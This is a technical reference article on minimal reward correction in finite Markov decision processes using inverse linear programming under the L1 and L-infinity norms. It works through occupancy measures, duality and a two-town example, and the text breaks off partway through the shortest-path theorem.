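# Minimal reward correction in Markov decision processes by inverse linear programming under the L1 and L-infinity norms

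## Markov decision processes, occupancy measures and the two norms

Minimal reward correction is a problem in inverse optimization, which starts from a decision and looks for an objective that would make it optimal. An observer guesses the reward an agent is pursuing, then finds that the agent's behavior does not maximize it. If the agent does maximize its own reward, the guess must be wrong, so the observer looks for the smallest change to the guess that makes the observed behavior optimal. Which change is smallest depends on how the observer measures it. Under the L1 or L-infinity norm, the search becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software can solve.

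Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, applied the idea to a patient deciding when to accept a liver from a living donor. Their initial guess assigned the same reward to every expected day of life, regardless of quality. The patient accepted the transplant earlier than was optimal under that guess. The correction lowered the reward for days before the transplant and left the reward for days after it unchanged. Erkin and colleagues suggested two compatible explanations: the patient may have judged their quality of life with the disease to be poor, or may have wanted the decision over with.

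Inverse optimization predates its use on patients, and Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, trace it to geophysics. Seismologists have rough estimates of how long a wave takes to cross each cell of ground, and they record when an earthquake's waves reach their stations. Assuming that the waves took the fastest paths, they adjust the estimated crossing times to fit the recorded arrivals. In general, the problem is to start from a given cost vector and find the nearest one under which a given feasible solution is optimal. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, describe the starting vector as "an a priori belief or estimate". When the starting vector is a reward, it is called the nominal reward, r̂, and the vector that the observer adds to it is called the correction, δ.

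### The decision problem

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. In state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because the reward and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much as the same reward now.

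When there are finitely many state-action pairs, a reward is a list of numbers, called entries, with one for each pair. A correction changes some of these entries.

A policy π gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, defines three quantities for evaluating a policy. The value V(s) is the expected discounted total reward from following the policy from state s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a once in state s and following the policy after that. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). In Rawat's chess comparison, V is the value of a position under a player's usual way of playing, Q is the value of the position together with the next move, and the advantage is how much that move improves on the player's usual play. A policy is optimal from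 every state exactly when no action in any state has a positive advantage, because switching to such an action would improve the policy.

The observed policy is the rule the observer saw the agent use to choose actions. Its regret is how much less it earns than another policy under the nominal reward. If no other policy is named, we compare it with the best policy.

A very small case is enough to show all of this at work. In the two-town example an agent starts at Home and moves to City or to Country, where it stays for good. Under the nominal reward, City pays 1 for every step spent there and every other entry is 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent moves to Country. (The example and the numbers computed from it are original to this reference.)

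Once in City, an agent collects a discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9), so V(City) = 10. Country gives no reward, so V(Country) = 0. Moving from Home to City earns nothing immediately but leads to a value of 10 one step later, so Q(Home, City) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving to Country has an action value of 0, and the observed policy always makes that move, so V(Home) = 0 under this policy. The advantage of City and the regret from Home are therefore both 9. The regret is nine times the largest entry of the nominal reward because the single choice at Home affects the reward at every later step.

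### The linear program over occupancies

Values describe a policy by what it earns. An occupancy measure describes it by where it spends its time. For each state-action pair, x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Prob(the agent is in s and takes a at step t), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

In the example, the agent is at Home only at step 0, so its occupancy there is 1. It is in Country at every later step, so its occupancy there is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The occupancies add up to 10, as they do in any process with this discount factor, because each step adds its discount weight to exactly one state-action pair.

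| Entry | Nominal reward | Occupancy if the agent moves to Country | Occupancy if the agent moves to City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, move to City | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Home, move to Country | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| City, stay | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Country, stay | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total earned, r̂·x | | 0 | 9 |

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, instead multiply every occupancy by 1 − γ so that the occupancies sum to 1. The Country policy would then have occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9. The unscaled version is more convenient for reward correction. A policy's expected discounted total is r·x, the sum over all entries of reward times occupancy, so raising the reward in one entry by one unit raises the total by exactly that entry's occupancy. Under the Country policy, an extra unit of reward on the move to Country adds 1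 to the total, and an extra unit on each step spent there adds 9.

Not every list of nonnegative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The list has to conserve flow, which means that for every state s′

Σₐ x(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

where α(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side is the flow out of the state. The right side is the flow in, from the start and from the states that lead there. For Country the condition reads 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9), which holds. Conversely, any nonnegative x that conserves flow comes from a policy, and one can read the policy off by dividing x(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s. Where that total is zero the agent never arrives, and the occupancies do not determine what it would do there.

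Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program: maximize r·x subject to flow conservation and x ≥ 0. Liu and Li (2026) write it in this form, with the same unscaled occupancies, in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. The feasible lists form a convex solid with flat faces, and a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of such a solid. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, as Rawat notes, so randomizing is never necessary. In the two-town example, the solid is a line segment. An agent that moves to City with probability p has occupancies p and 1 − p for the two moves and 9p and 9(1 − p) for the two towns, and it earns 9p. The optimum is the end of the segment where p = 1, while the observed policy is the end where p = 0, the worst policy available under the nominal reward.

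### The dual program and complementary slackness

Every linear program has a dual. If the original problem is a maximization, the dual is a minimization. Dalhousie University's *LP Duality and Complementary Slackness* states that no feasible solution of the maximization has a higher objective value than any feasible solution of the minimization, and that the two values are equal at the optimum. A feasible solution of each problem, with matching values, therefore proves that both solutions are optimal.

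For a Markov decision process the dual has one variable V(s) for each state and one constraint for each entry:

minimize Σₛ α(s) V(s) subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a.

One can read V(s) as a proposed upper bound on what any policy could earn from s. The constraint requires this bound to be at least the immediate reward of each action plus the discounted expected bound at the next state. Lowering the bounds as far as the constraints allow gives the optimal values.

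In the example, the constraint at City is V(City) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(City), so V(City) ≥ 10. The constraint at Country is V(Country) ≥ 0.9 V(Country), so V(Country) ≥ 0. At Home, V(Home) must be at least 0.9 V(City) and at least 0.9 V(Country). The agent starts at Home, so the objective is V(Home), and its minimum is 9. The policy that moves to City earns 9, which equals this minimum, so it is optimal under the nominal reward.

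The same machinery shows exactly where a policy that is not optimal loses ground. Take any V that satisfies the constraints and, for each entry, compute how far the left side exceeds the right. The name for this difference in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) is Bellman slack. Now multiply each flow equation by V(s′), add the equations up, and subtract r·x from both sides. The result is

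Σₛ α(s) V(s) − r·x = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · slack(s, a).

The gap between the ceiling and what the policy earns is the sum, over all entries, of occupancy times slack. (The mean-field paper proves this for a fixed number of steps; the discounted version needs only the algebra just given.) No term in the sum can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when every entry with positive occupancy has zero slack, a condition called complementary slackness. Lehigh University's *IE316 Lecture 12* illustrates it with a factory that makes only products whose selling price equals the cost of the resources used to make them. Likewise, an optimal agent takes only actions whose reward and prospects together reach the ceiling. A corrected reward must make the observed policy satisfy this condition.

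Entries that the agent never visits add nothing to the sum, whatever their slack. A policy can therefore be optimal from its starting state and still choose badly in states it never reaches. This can't happen in the two-town example, because each town offers only one action.

The observed policy has a gap of 9. With V(Home) = 9, V(City) = 10 and V(Country) = 0, the whole gap comes from the move to Country, which has a slack of 9 and an occupancy of 1, while staying in Country has no slack. The objective counts only Home, so V(Country) can be anything from 0 to 10 without changing the minimum. At V(Country) = 10, the move has no slack, and staying in Country has a slack of 1 and an occupancy of 9, so the total is still 9. Rawat removes the ambiguity by giving every state a positive weight in the objective, which forces V(Country) down to 0. That is sensible when the aim is to compute the optimal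 values. An observer who wants to repair the reward has reason to leave V(Country) free, because either one large error at the move to Country or a small error at every later step can account for the same regret.

### Two ways to measure a change

The L1 norm of a correction is the sum of the absolute changes over all entries, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any entry. For Rawat's example vector (3, −4, 1), the L1 norm is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and the L-infinity norm is 4.

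Ahuja and Orlin motivate the two norms with road tolls. Drivers pick the routes that are cheapest for themselves, and the resulting traffic may not have the lowest total cost. A planner who knows the lowest-cost pattern can add tolls until the drivers' own choices produce it. This is an inverse problem because the planner fixes the flow in advance and adjusts the costs to match. The problem uses the L1 norm if the planner wants to minimize the total toll, and the L-infinity norm if the planner wants to minimize the highest toll on any one road.

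Minimizing the total toll can conflict with minimizing the highest toll. Ignoring congestion, suppose tolls must add 6 to the cost of each of two routes. Each route has three roads, one of which is shared. The L1 solution puts a toll of 6 on the shared road, where a toll has the most effect because it counts toward both routes. This gives the smallest possible total, 6, but drivers on that road face a steep charge. The L-infinity solution puts a toll of 2 on all five roads, since each of them helps. This lowers the highest toll to 2, also the smallest possible, but raises the total to 10.

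Unlike a toll, a reward correction can lower a reward as well as raise it, and both norms count a cut of 1 the same as a rise of 1. Neither norm depends on how often the agent collects the reward being changed. In the two-town example, changing the reward for moving to Country by 1 has the same size under either norm as changing the reward for staying there by 1, although the occupancies are 1 and 9.

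Chan and colleagues separate design problems, in which someone sets prices or incentives to bring about a decision, from estimation problems, in which someone tries to learn what lay behind a decision already made. Setting tolls is a design problem, and because drivers pay them, the planner has a practical reason to care about the total or the maximum. Correcting a guess about an agent is an estimation problem and involves no payment, so the choice of norm has to rest on a view about how the guess is likely to be wrong.

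## The inverse linear program for observed behavior

Under either norm, the corrected reward must come from the set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal. The history of the method is largely a search for a compact description of that set. According to Heuberger's *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization*, Burton and Toint were the first to study the inverse shortest path problem, in 1992. They measured changes by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which gave them a quadratic program, as Ahmed and Guan note in *The Inverse Optimal Value Problem*. To make a given path shortest, they required it to be no longer than any other path. Chan and colleagues point out that this approach requires enumerating every feasible solution, which is rarely practical. For example, a decision process with 20 states and three actions in each has about 3.5 billion deterministic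 policies.

Zhang and Liu (1996) used the optimality conditions of linear programming to develop a general method for inverse linear programs. The method searches for a dual solution that proves the observed solution optimal, which removes the need to compare it with every alternative. Under the L1 norm, this search is itself a linear program. *A further study on inverse linear programming problems* (Zhang and Liu, 1999) extended the method to the L-infinity norm. Ahuja and Orlin then treated both norms together, covering shortest paths, assignments, minimum cuts and network flows. They also proved that, under some mild conditions, if a problem with a linear objective can be solved in polynomial time, so can its inverse under either norm.

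In 2010 Erkin and colleagues applied the method to Markov decision processes in their transplant study, and Chan and colleagues later stated the resulting program for any finite process. Meanwhile, machine learning researchers had been working on the same question, how to infer a reward from behavior, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. The two groups largely ignored each other's work. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, still describe the connection between the two fields as underexplored.

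### The constraints

A policy is optimal exactly when some V satisfies the constraints of the dual program and has zero slack on every entry the policy uses. In the forward problem the reward is fixed and V is unknown. In the inverse problem both are unknown, and the reward is r = r̂ + δ. For each state s, the conditions are

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) if a is the observed action,

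V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) if a is any other action.

The equalities make V(s) the value of the observed policy under the corrected reward. The inequalities ensure that no other action has a positive advantage. Chan and colleagues write the conditions for a deterministic policy. If the observed policy randomizes, the equality applies to every action that it takes with positive probability. (The survey's displayed set of feasible rewards leaves out the discount factor, but the program below it has γ in the right places.)

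Minimal reward correction means finding the δ and V that satisfy these conditions with the smallest possible ‖δ‖. The transition probabilities and the discount factor are known, so no constraint multiplies one unknown by another, and all the constraints are linear. The norm is not linear because it contains absolute values. Ahuja and Orlin remove them in the standard way, by splitting each change into a nonnegative increase and a nonnegative decrease. For the L1 norm, they minimize the sum of all increases and decreases. For the L-infinity norm, they add one more variable, require every increase and decrease not to exceed it, and minimize that variable.

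In the two-town example, the equality for staying in Country gives V(Country) = 10 r(Country, stay). Similarly, V(City) must be at least 10 r(City, stay). Substituting both into the conditions at Home leaves a single requirement:

r(Home, move to Country) + 9 r(Country, stay) ≥ r(Home, move to City) + 9 r(City, stay).

The coefficients are the occupancies of the two policies. Under the nominal reward, the left side is 0 and the right side is 9, so the requirement fails by 9, which is the regret. A correction must close this gap and can change any of the four entries to do so.

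One can also replace the separate equalities with a single equation that sets the gap between Σₛ α(s) V(s) and the observed policy's total r·x to zero. Chan and colleagues show that the two formulations are equivalent for inverse linear programs, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the single equation for decision processes. The single equation is useful when the demonstrator may be imperfect, because one can relax it to allow a gap of at most ε.

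### Optimality in every state or only where the agent goes

Chan and colleagues impose an equality in every state, including states that the agent may never reach, because their dual program gives each state the same positive weight. Junca and Leiva get the same effect by assuming that the agent has some chance of starting in each state.

If the agent always starts in the same state, optimality from that state is a weaker condition. It requires an equality only for entries with positive occupancy, and an inequality for all others. In a state the agent never visits, the condition is an inequality for every action, whatever the policy prescribes there.

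A variation on the two-town example, original to this reference, shows how the choice can matter. Suppose the agent moves to City, which is optimal under the nominal reward, and that an agent in Country can either farm, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or sit idle for no reward. An observer who has only watched the agent has nothing to correct. Another observer has the agent's complete plan, which is to sit idle if it is ever in Country. If that observer requires optimality in every state, the reward needs correcting because farming earns more than idling, even though the agent never goes to Country.

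Requiring the policy to be optimal in every state adds constraints, so it can never make the minimal correction smaller. This requirement makes sense when the observer has the policy itself, such as a written treatment protocol or a program. Observed behavior alone supports only the weaker requirement, because nobody has seen what the agent would do in other states.

If observations are missing for states that the agent did visit, the observer has to work out the actions and the reward together. Chan and colleagues show that an inverse linear program with a partly known solution contains products of unknowns, which makes it much harder to solve.

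Under both requirements, the observed policy only has to be one of the optimal policies. Buchheim and Duer (2026), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, call this the optimistic scenario and contrast it with a pessimistic one, in which every optimal solution must belong to the target set. Minimal correction is optimistic in this sense, so in the two-town example it makes Country only as good as City and leaves the agent indifferent between them.

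### Why the program needs a nominal reward

The program always has a solution. If every reward is zero, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal. In terms of the constraints, r = 0 and V = 0 turn each equality and inequality into a comparison of 0 with 0. The correction that produces this reward is δ = −r̂, so the minimal correction is never larger than the nominal reward itself. In the two-town example this gives an upper limit of 1 under both norms. (The guarantee can fail if the observer restricts the reward, for example by insisting that City must pay something.)

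The zero reward is consistent with any behavior, so it gives no information about this agent. The same is true of a constant reward. If every entry is c, every policy has value c/(1 − γ), so the observed policy is no better than any other.

Kim and colleagues describe the set of feasible rewards as a cone with its tip at zero. A reward r makes x optimal if r·(x − x′) ≥ 0 for the occupancy measure x′ of every other policy, and these inequalities still hold after multiplying r by any positive number. The smallest reward consistent with the behavior is r = 0, the tip of the cone.

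Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have tried several ways to avoid this. Kim and colleagues require the reward's entries to be nonnegative and sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows the constant one, and they warn that a solver may return it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) maximizes the margin by which the observed actions beat the alternatives, while capping the size of each entry and penalizing the reward's L1 norm. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists such margins and prior beliefs as the usual remedies.

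Minimal correction starts from the observer's prior guess r̂ and measures distance from r̂ instead of from zero. The zero reward is therefore only one candidate among many, and choosing it discards everything in the guess. It may still be a minimal correction if r̂ has few nonzero entries, since setting them all to zero may change r̂ no more than any other correction would. Junca and Leiva use a prior guess in a similar way for imperfect experts, but distance from the guess is one term in a broader objective.

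### The smallest change for fixed values

The program has one correction for each state-action pair and one value for each state. The corrections are easy to find once the values are known. Fix any V and compute the slack of each entry under the nominal reward:

slack(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − r̂(s, a).

V need not satisfy the dual constraints for r̂, so the slack can be negative. A positive slack means that the action falls short of V(s), and a negative slack means that it looks better than V(s) allows. Adding δ(s, a) to the reward reduces the slack by δ(s, a). The slack after the correction has to be zero for an observed action and at least zero for any other. The smallest changes that achieve this are

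δ(s, a) = slack(s, a) if a is the observed action,

δ(s, a) = min(0, slack(s, a)) if a is any other action.

The rule raises or lowers the reward of each observed action until the action's value equals V. It lowers the reward of an unchosen action only if that action's value exceeds V, since the value can fall below V without affecting optimality. If the observer requires optimality only from the start state, actions in unvisited states count as unchosen.

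This is Ahuja and Orlin's rule with the signs reversed, because they minimize costs. They derive it separately for the L1 and L-infinity norms and get the same formula because, for a fixed V, the constraint on one entry does not involve the change to any other. The rule makes every individual change as small as possible, so it minimizes both the sum and the maximum. The choice of norm can affect only which V is best. One can therefore eliminate the corrections and search over V alone, with one unknown for each state.

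Under the L-infinity norm, other corrections may be equally good, since enlarging a change does not increase the norm until it exceeds the maximum. Zhang and Liu (1999) therefore move every entry that needs a change by the full maximum. This keeps the observed solution optimal if each of its variables is either zero or at an upper bound, because overshooting then only increases its advantage over other solutions. Occupancies have no such upper bounds, so if a correction raises an observed entry too far, another policy that uses the entry more heavily may become better than the observed one.

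### Two simple corrections

The fixed-V rule turns any guess at V into a feasible correction. Two guesses suggest themselves, and both can give corrections much larger than necessary. (Their application to decision processes is worked out for this reference.)

An observer might correct the rewards while keeping the nominal optimal values fixed. No action's value exceeds the optimal value of its state, so the observer leaves the rewards of unchosen actions unchanged. The observer raises the reward of each observed action by the amount that action falls short of the best one. In the two-town example, V(Home) = 9 and V(Country) = 0, so the move to Country falls short by 9, and its reward rises from 0 to 9.

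For shortest paths, this method gives a minimal correction under the L1 norm. Zhang and Liu's 1999 paper proves that keeping the optimal dual values and changing only the entries in use is minimal if the observed solution consists of zeros and ones and some optimal solution lies between 0 and 1. A path meets this condition because it uses each road once or not at all, so cutting a minute from any road on the path shortens the trip by one minute. Discounted occupancies generally don't meet the condition. For example, the Country policy has occupancies of 1 and 9.

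Alternatively, the observer might keep the observed policy's own values under the nominal reward. The observed actions then have zero slack, so their rewards need no change. The slack of every other action is minus its advantage, so the rule lowers the reward of each action with a positive advantage by that amount. In the example, V(Home) is now 0 and the move to City has an advantage of 9, so its reward falls from 0 to −9.

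| Values held fixed | V(Home) | V(City) | V(Country) | Resulting correction | Size under either norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimal values | 9 | 10 | 0 | Move to Country: +9 | 9 |
| Observed policy's own values | 0 | 10 | 0 | Move to City: −9 | 9 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stay in City: −1 | 1 |

Setting the nominal reward to zero, as in the last row, is a far smaller change than either of the others. The regret comes from a reward that the agent receives at every step in City, but both simple corrections offset it at Home, where the agent chooses only once. These corrections therefore grow with the discount factor. At 0.99 both reach 99, while setting the nominal reward to zero is still a change of 1.

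The simple corrections are poor estimates of how much the reward has to change, but they are useful as a check. They need no optimization beyond solving or evaluating the original decision process, and the smaller of the two is an upper bound on the minimal correction. They also show the observer which actions are hard to explain.

### Regret per unit of occupancy change

The size of any feasible correction is an upper bound on the minimum size. Proving that no smaller correction exists also requires a lower bound, which any policy that outperforms the observed one under the nominal reward provides.

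Let x be the occupancy measure of the observed policy and x′ that of another policy. The observed policy is optimal after the correction only if (r̂ + δ)·x ≥ (r̂ + δ)·x′. Moving the nominal reward to one side gives

δ·(x − x′) ≥ r̂·(x′ − x).

The right side is the observed policy's regret relative to the other policy. The left side is how much the correction improves the observed policy's return relative to the other policy's. The maximum improvement depends on the size of the correction and the distance between the two occupancy measures.

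If the absolute changes in reward may sum to at most 1, the L1 norm of δ is at most 1. The most effective correction then puts the entire change on the entry where the occupancies differ most, and the gain is the largest absolute difference, which is the L-infinity norm of x − x′. If instead each entry may change by at most 1, the most effective correction changes every entry by 1 in the direction that increases the gain. The gain is then the sum of the absolute differences, which is the L1 norm of x − x′. The largest gain from a correction of size 1 is called the dual norm, and the L1 and L-infinity norms are each other's duals.

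A correction of size ‖δ‖ can therefore gain at most ‖δ‖ times the dual norm of x − x′. To overcome the regret, ‖δ‖ must be at least the regret divided by that dual norm. Every competing policy gives such a limit, and the highest of these limits turns out to be attainable:

size of the minimal correction = max over all policies of regret ÷ dual norm of (x′ − x),

where the maximum runs over policies whose occupancies differ from x, and the minimum correction is zero if none of them has positive regret.

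Attainability follows from a theorem of Sokkalingam's, which Heuberger's survey reports. It covers any linear problem over a polyhedron and any norm. The theorem equates the smallest change in the objective with the largest improvement available, under the original objective, from a feasible step whose dual norm is at most 1. For a decision process, the feasible steps away from x are the differences x′ − x, multiplied by any positive number. Every x′ that conserves flow is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the largest improvement per unit of step is the ratio in the formula. (The statement in terms of policies and regret is derived for this reference.)

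In the two-town example, moving to City instead of Country changes the occupancies of the two moves by 1 each and those of the two towns by 9 each, so the largest change is 9 and the sum of the changes is 20. The regret is 9, so the minimal correction has size 9/9 = 1 under the L1 norm and 9/20 = 0.45 under the L-infinity norm. Removing City's reward is therefore a minimal correction under the L1 norm but not under the L-infinity norm.

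The maximum has to include randomized policies, even though some deterministic policy is always optimal in the forward problem. Suppose there are two cities, each with a reward of 1 per step, and an agent in Country alternates between a farm and a forest, starting at the farm, with no reward at either. This example is also original to this reference. The farm's occupancy is 0.9 + 0.729 + … ≈ 4.74, and the forest's is about 4.26. Moving to either city has a regret of 9 and adds 9 to that city's occupancy, so each of these policies gives a lower bound of only 1 on the L1 correction. If the agent chooses a city by tossing a coin, the regret is still 9, but each city's occupancy rises by only 4.5. The largest change is now the loss of 4.74 at the farm, so the lower bound rises to 9/4.74 = 1.9. Raising the farm's reward by 1.9 attains this bound exactly.

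A correction of 1 would be enough for either city alone, but the observed policy has to match both. The coin toss reflects this because it combines the two alternatives in one policy.

Ahuja and Orlin's dual programs find the maximum directly, without trying policies one by one. When the programs are adapted to rewards, the unknown is a change in occupancy y that conserves flow, with nothing entering from outside. y(s, a) cannot be negative for a state-action pair the agent never uses, since there is no occupancy to remove. The program maximizes the nominal gain r̂·y, with every |y(s, a)| at most 1 for the L1 norm, or with the absolute values summing to 1 for the L-infinity norm. Adding a small enough multiple of y to x gives the occupancy measure of a policy with the same ratio of regret to change. The dual variables of this program are the values V, and the fixed-V rule turns them into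 the correction.

The formula also covers optimality in every state, as long as the occupancies come from a starting distribution that gives each state a positive probability. The exact probabilities affect the regret and occupancies of individual policies but not the maximum, because the constraints on the corrected reward do not depend on them.

The correction must be large when some policy earns much more than the observed policy under the nominal reward but has almost the same occupancy. If the better policy's occupancy is very different, small changes in reward can add up to cancel the regret, so large regret alone does not imply a large correction.

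## The L1 correction: the smallest total change

The ratio of regret to occupancy change gives the size of a minimal correction, but doesn't show which rewards change. The L1 norm counts a unit of change equally in every entry, so the correction changes the entries where each unit most reduces the gap between the observed policy and its rivals. These are usually the rewards of states where the agent would spend a long time, even when the puzzling behavior was a single choice elsewhere.

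### The linear program and its dual

Write each change as δ(s, a) = δ⁺(s, a) − δ⁻(s, a), where δ⁺ is an increase, δ⁻ is a decrease, and neither is negative. The L1 program is

minimize Σₛ,ₐ [δ⁺(s, a) + δ⁻(s, a)]

subject to

V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − δ⁺(s, a) + δ⁻(s, a) = r̂(s, a) if a is the observed action,

V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − δ⁺(s, a) + δ⁻(s, a) ≥ r̂(s, a) if a is any other action.

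The values V(s) can have either sign. A minimal correction never has both an increase and a decrease in the same entry, because subtracting the same amount from both would reduce the total without changing δ.

The dual has one variable y(s, a) for each of these constraints:

maximize Σₛ,ₐ r̂(s, a) y(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ y(s′, a) = γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) y(s, a) for every state s′,

−1 ≤ y(s, a) ≤ 1 for every entry,

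y(s, a) ≥ 0 if a is not the observed action.

Here y is again a change in occupancy that represents a deviation from the observed policy. The dual maximizes the gain in nominal reward from this deviation, with no entry's occupancy changing by more than 1. The limit is 1 for every entry because the L1 norm gives each unit of correction a weight of 1.

Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part I*, describe the dual as the original problem with two changes. The first adds the caps, which keep every variable within 1 of its observed value. The second drops any constraint that is not binding at the observed solution. For a decision process, this second change allows the occupancy of any entry the agent uses to go negative. If an observed entry has an occupancy of 0.3, the best deviation may subtract 1 from it. No policy could do this, so the deviation gives only a direction in which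 to change the policy.

### Which entries can change

A short argument connects the two programs. After a correction δ the observed policy is optimal, so no deviation y can be profitable under the corrected reward, and (r̂ + δ)·y ≤ 0. Therefore

r̂·y ≤ −δ·y ≤ Σₛ,ₐ |δ(s, a)| |y(s, a)| ≤ Σₛ,ₐ |δ(s, a)|.

The left end is the deviation's profit and the right end is the size of the correction. When both are optimal, the two ends are equal, so every inequality in the chain must be an equality. The last one is an equality only if |y(s, a)| = 1 wherever δ(s, a) is not zero. The middle one requires δ and y to have opposite signs. This is complementary slackness again, and it gives a rule for each entry:

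- The correction can raise a reward only where the best deviation reduces the occupancy by the full 1.
- It can lower a reward only where the best deviation increases the occupancy by the full 1.
- Every other reward stays as it was.

If the best deviation changes an entry's occupancy by 0.5, a one-unit change in that entry's reward reduces the deviation's profit by only 0.5, while the same amount of change in an entry at its cap reduces it by 1.

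One optimal deviation is enough to rule out changes in every minimal correction, including those the solver did not return. In *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, Lu (2026) calls this kind of proof for L1 problems a "dual certificate". However, an entry at its cap may or may not change.

### The two-town example

In the two-town example nothing enters Home from outside, so any increase in moves to City must equal the decrease in moves to Country. Each unit of change in a move changes the occupancy of the town it leads to by 9. Every deviation therefore has the form

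y = t × (1, −1, 9, −9)

for the move to City, the move to Country, staying in City and staying in Country. The caps allow t to be at most 1/9. At that value, the two moves change by 1/9 and the two towns by 1. The only nominal reward is 1 for staying in City, so the profit is 1, which matches the ratio of regret to occupancy change, 9/9.

This deviation corresponds to an agent that moves to City with probability 1/9 instead of never. The agent would spend one discounted step in City and eight in Country, while the observed policy spends none in City and nine in Country, so the caps allow at most this much movement toward City.

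Only the towns reach their caps, so no minimal correction changes the reward of either move. A minimal correction can lower City's reward, raise Country's, or do both. With the rewards of the moves left at zero, Country only has to give as much reward per step as City, so it is enough for the decrease in City's reward and the increase in Country's to add up to 1.

| Correction | City pays | Country pays | Value of starting at Home | Total change |
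|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower City by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower City and raise Country by 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Raise Country by 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Raise the move to Country by 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Lower the move to City by 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The first three corrections have the same total change, so the L1 norm cannot be used to choose between them, but they describe different agents. In the first, the agent gets no reward from City and has nowhere better to go. In the third, it likes Country as much as the observer thought it liked City.

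The last two are the simple corrections at Home. They require nine times as much total change because the agent moves once but spends nine discounted steps in a town. The leverage of an entry is how much one unit of change in its reward narrows the gap with a particular rival policy. It equals the difference between the two policies' occupancies of that entry, so an entry that both policies use equally often has no leverage, even if the agent spends a lot of time there.

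The dual solution also shows how sensitive the size of the correction is to the starting guess: for small changes in the guess for (s, a), it changes at the rate y(s, a). If the observer had guessed 1.1 for City, the correction would be 1.1. If the observer had kept City at 1 but guessed 0.1 for the move to City, the regret would rise from 9 to 9.1, but the correction would rise only to about 1.01.

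### Long-lasting states attract the correction

The leverage depends on the discount factor. An agent that moves to a town at step 1 and stays has an occupancy of γ/(1 − γ) there. At γ = 0.5 this is 1, the same as for the choice at Home, so all four entries reach their caps together and the observer can put the correction in any of them.

When γ is below 0.5, the smallest correction changes the rewards of the moves instead of the towns. At γ = 0.4, the occupancy of a town is 0.67, less than that of the choice, and the regret is 0.67. The smallest correction changes the reward of one of the moves by 0.67, or splits that amount between them, while removing City's reward would require a total change of 1. (This calculation and the variations on the example below are original to this reference.) Two observers who see the same behavior and start from the same guess can therefore reach different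 explanations because they disagree about the agent's patience. An observer who assumes a patient agent will correct the rewards of the towns, while one who assumes a very impatient agent will correct the rewards of the moves.

City and Country tie because both last forever. Suppose instead that Country lasts for one step, after which the agent goes to an End state with a fixed reward of 0. Country's occupancy is now 0.9, so matching City by raising Country alone would take an increase of 9/0.9 = 10. The best deviation still increases City's occupancy by 1, but it reduces Country's by only 0.1. City is the only adjustable entry at its cap, so the only minimal correction is to lower City by 1.

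Holding the reward of End fixed does not affect the result. The agent spends 8.1 discounted steps there, so an observer who could change that reward would have to raise it by 9/8.1 ≈ 1.11, which is more than 1.

Now let Country last forever and City last for one step before the same End state. City is worth 0.9 from Home, so the regret is 0.9. Removing City's reward would still take a total change of 1. But an extra 0.1 in Country repeats at every step and also adds up to 0.9. This is now the only minimal correction, so the smallest total change falls from 1 to 0.1.

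In both variations, the whole correction goes to the town where the agent stays longer. The behavior gives no evidence that the observer's mistake was about that town, because the agent makes the same decision to go to Country in both variations and only the length of its stay in each town differs. An observer who concludes that the corrected entry is the one they guessed wrongly is relying on an assumption built into the L1 norm, that an error of 1 in a lasting reward is as plausible as an error of 1 in a passing one.

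### The shortest-path theorem

For some problems no entry has more leverage than any other, and the inverse problem becomes very easy. The best-known case is the shortest path from one point to another. Suppose that every change counts equally, which Ahuja and Orlin call unit weights, and that no loop has a negative total cost. The observer wants to make a given path a shortest one. Ahuja and Orlin prove that solving the original shortest-path problem is enough:

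1. Find the shortest distance from the start to every point on the network.
2. For each arc on the observed path, compute its excess: the distance to the point where it begins, plus its own cost, minus the distance to the point where it ends.
3. Lower the cost of each arc on the observed path by its excess, and leave every other cost alone.

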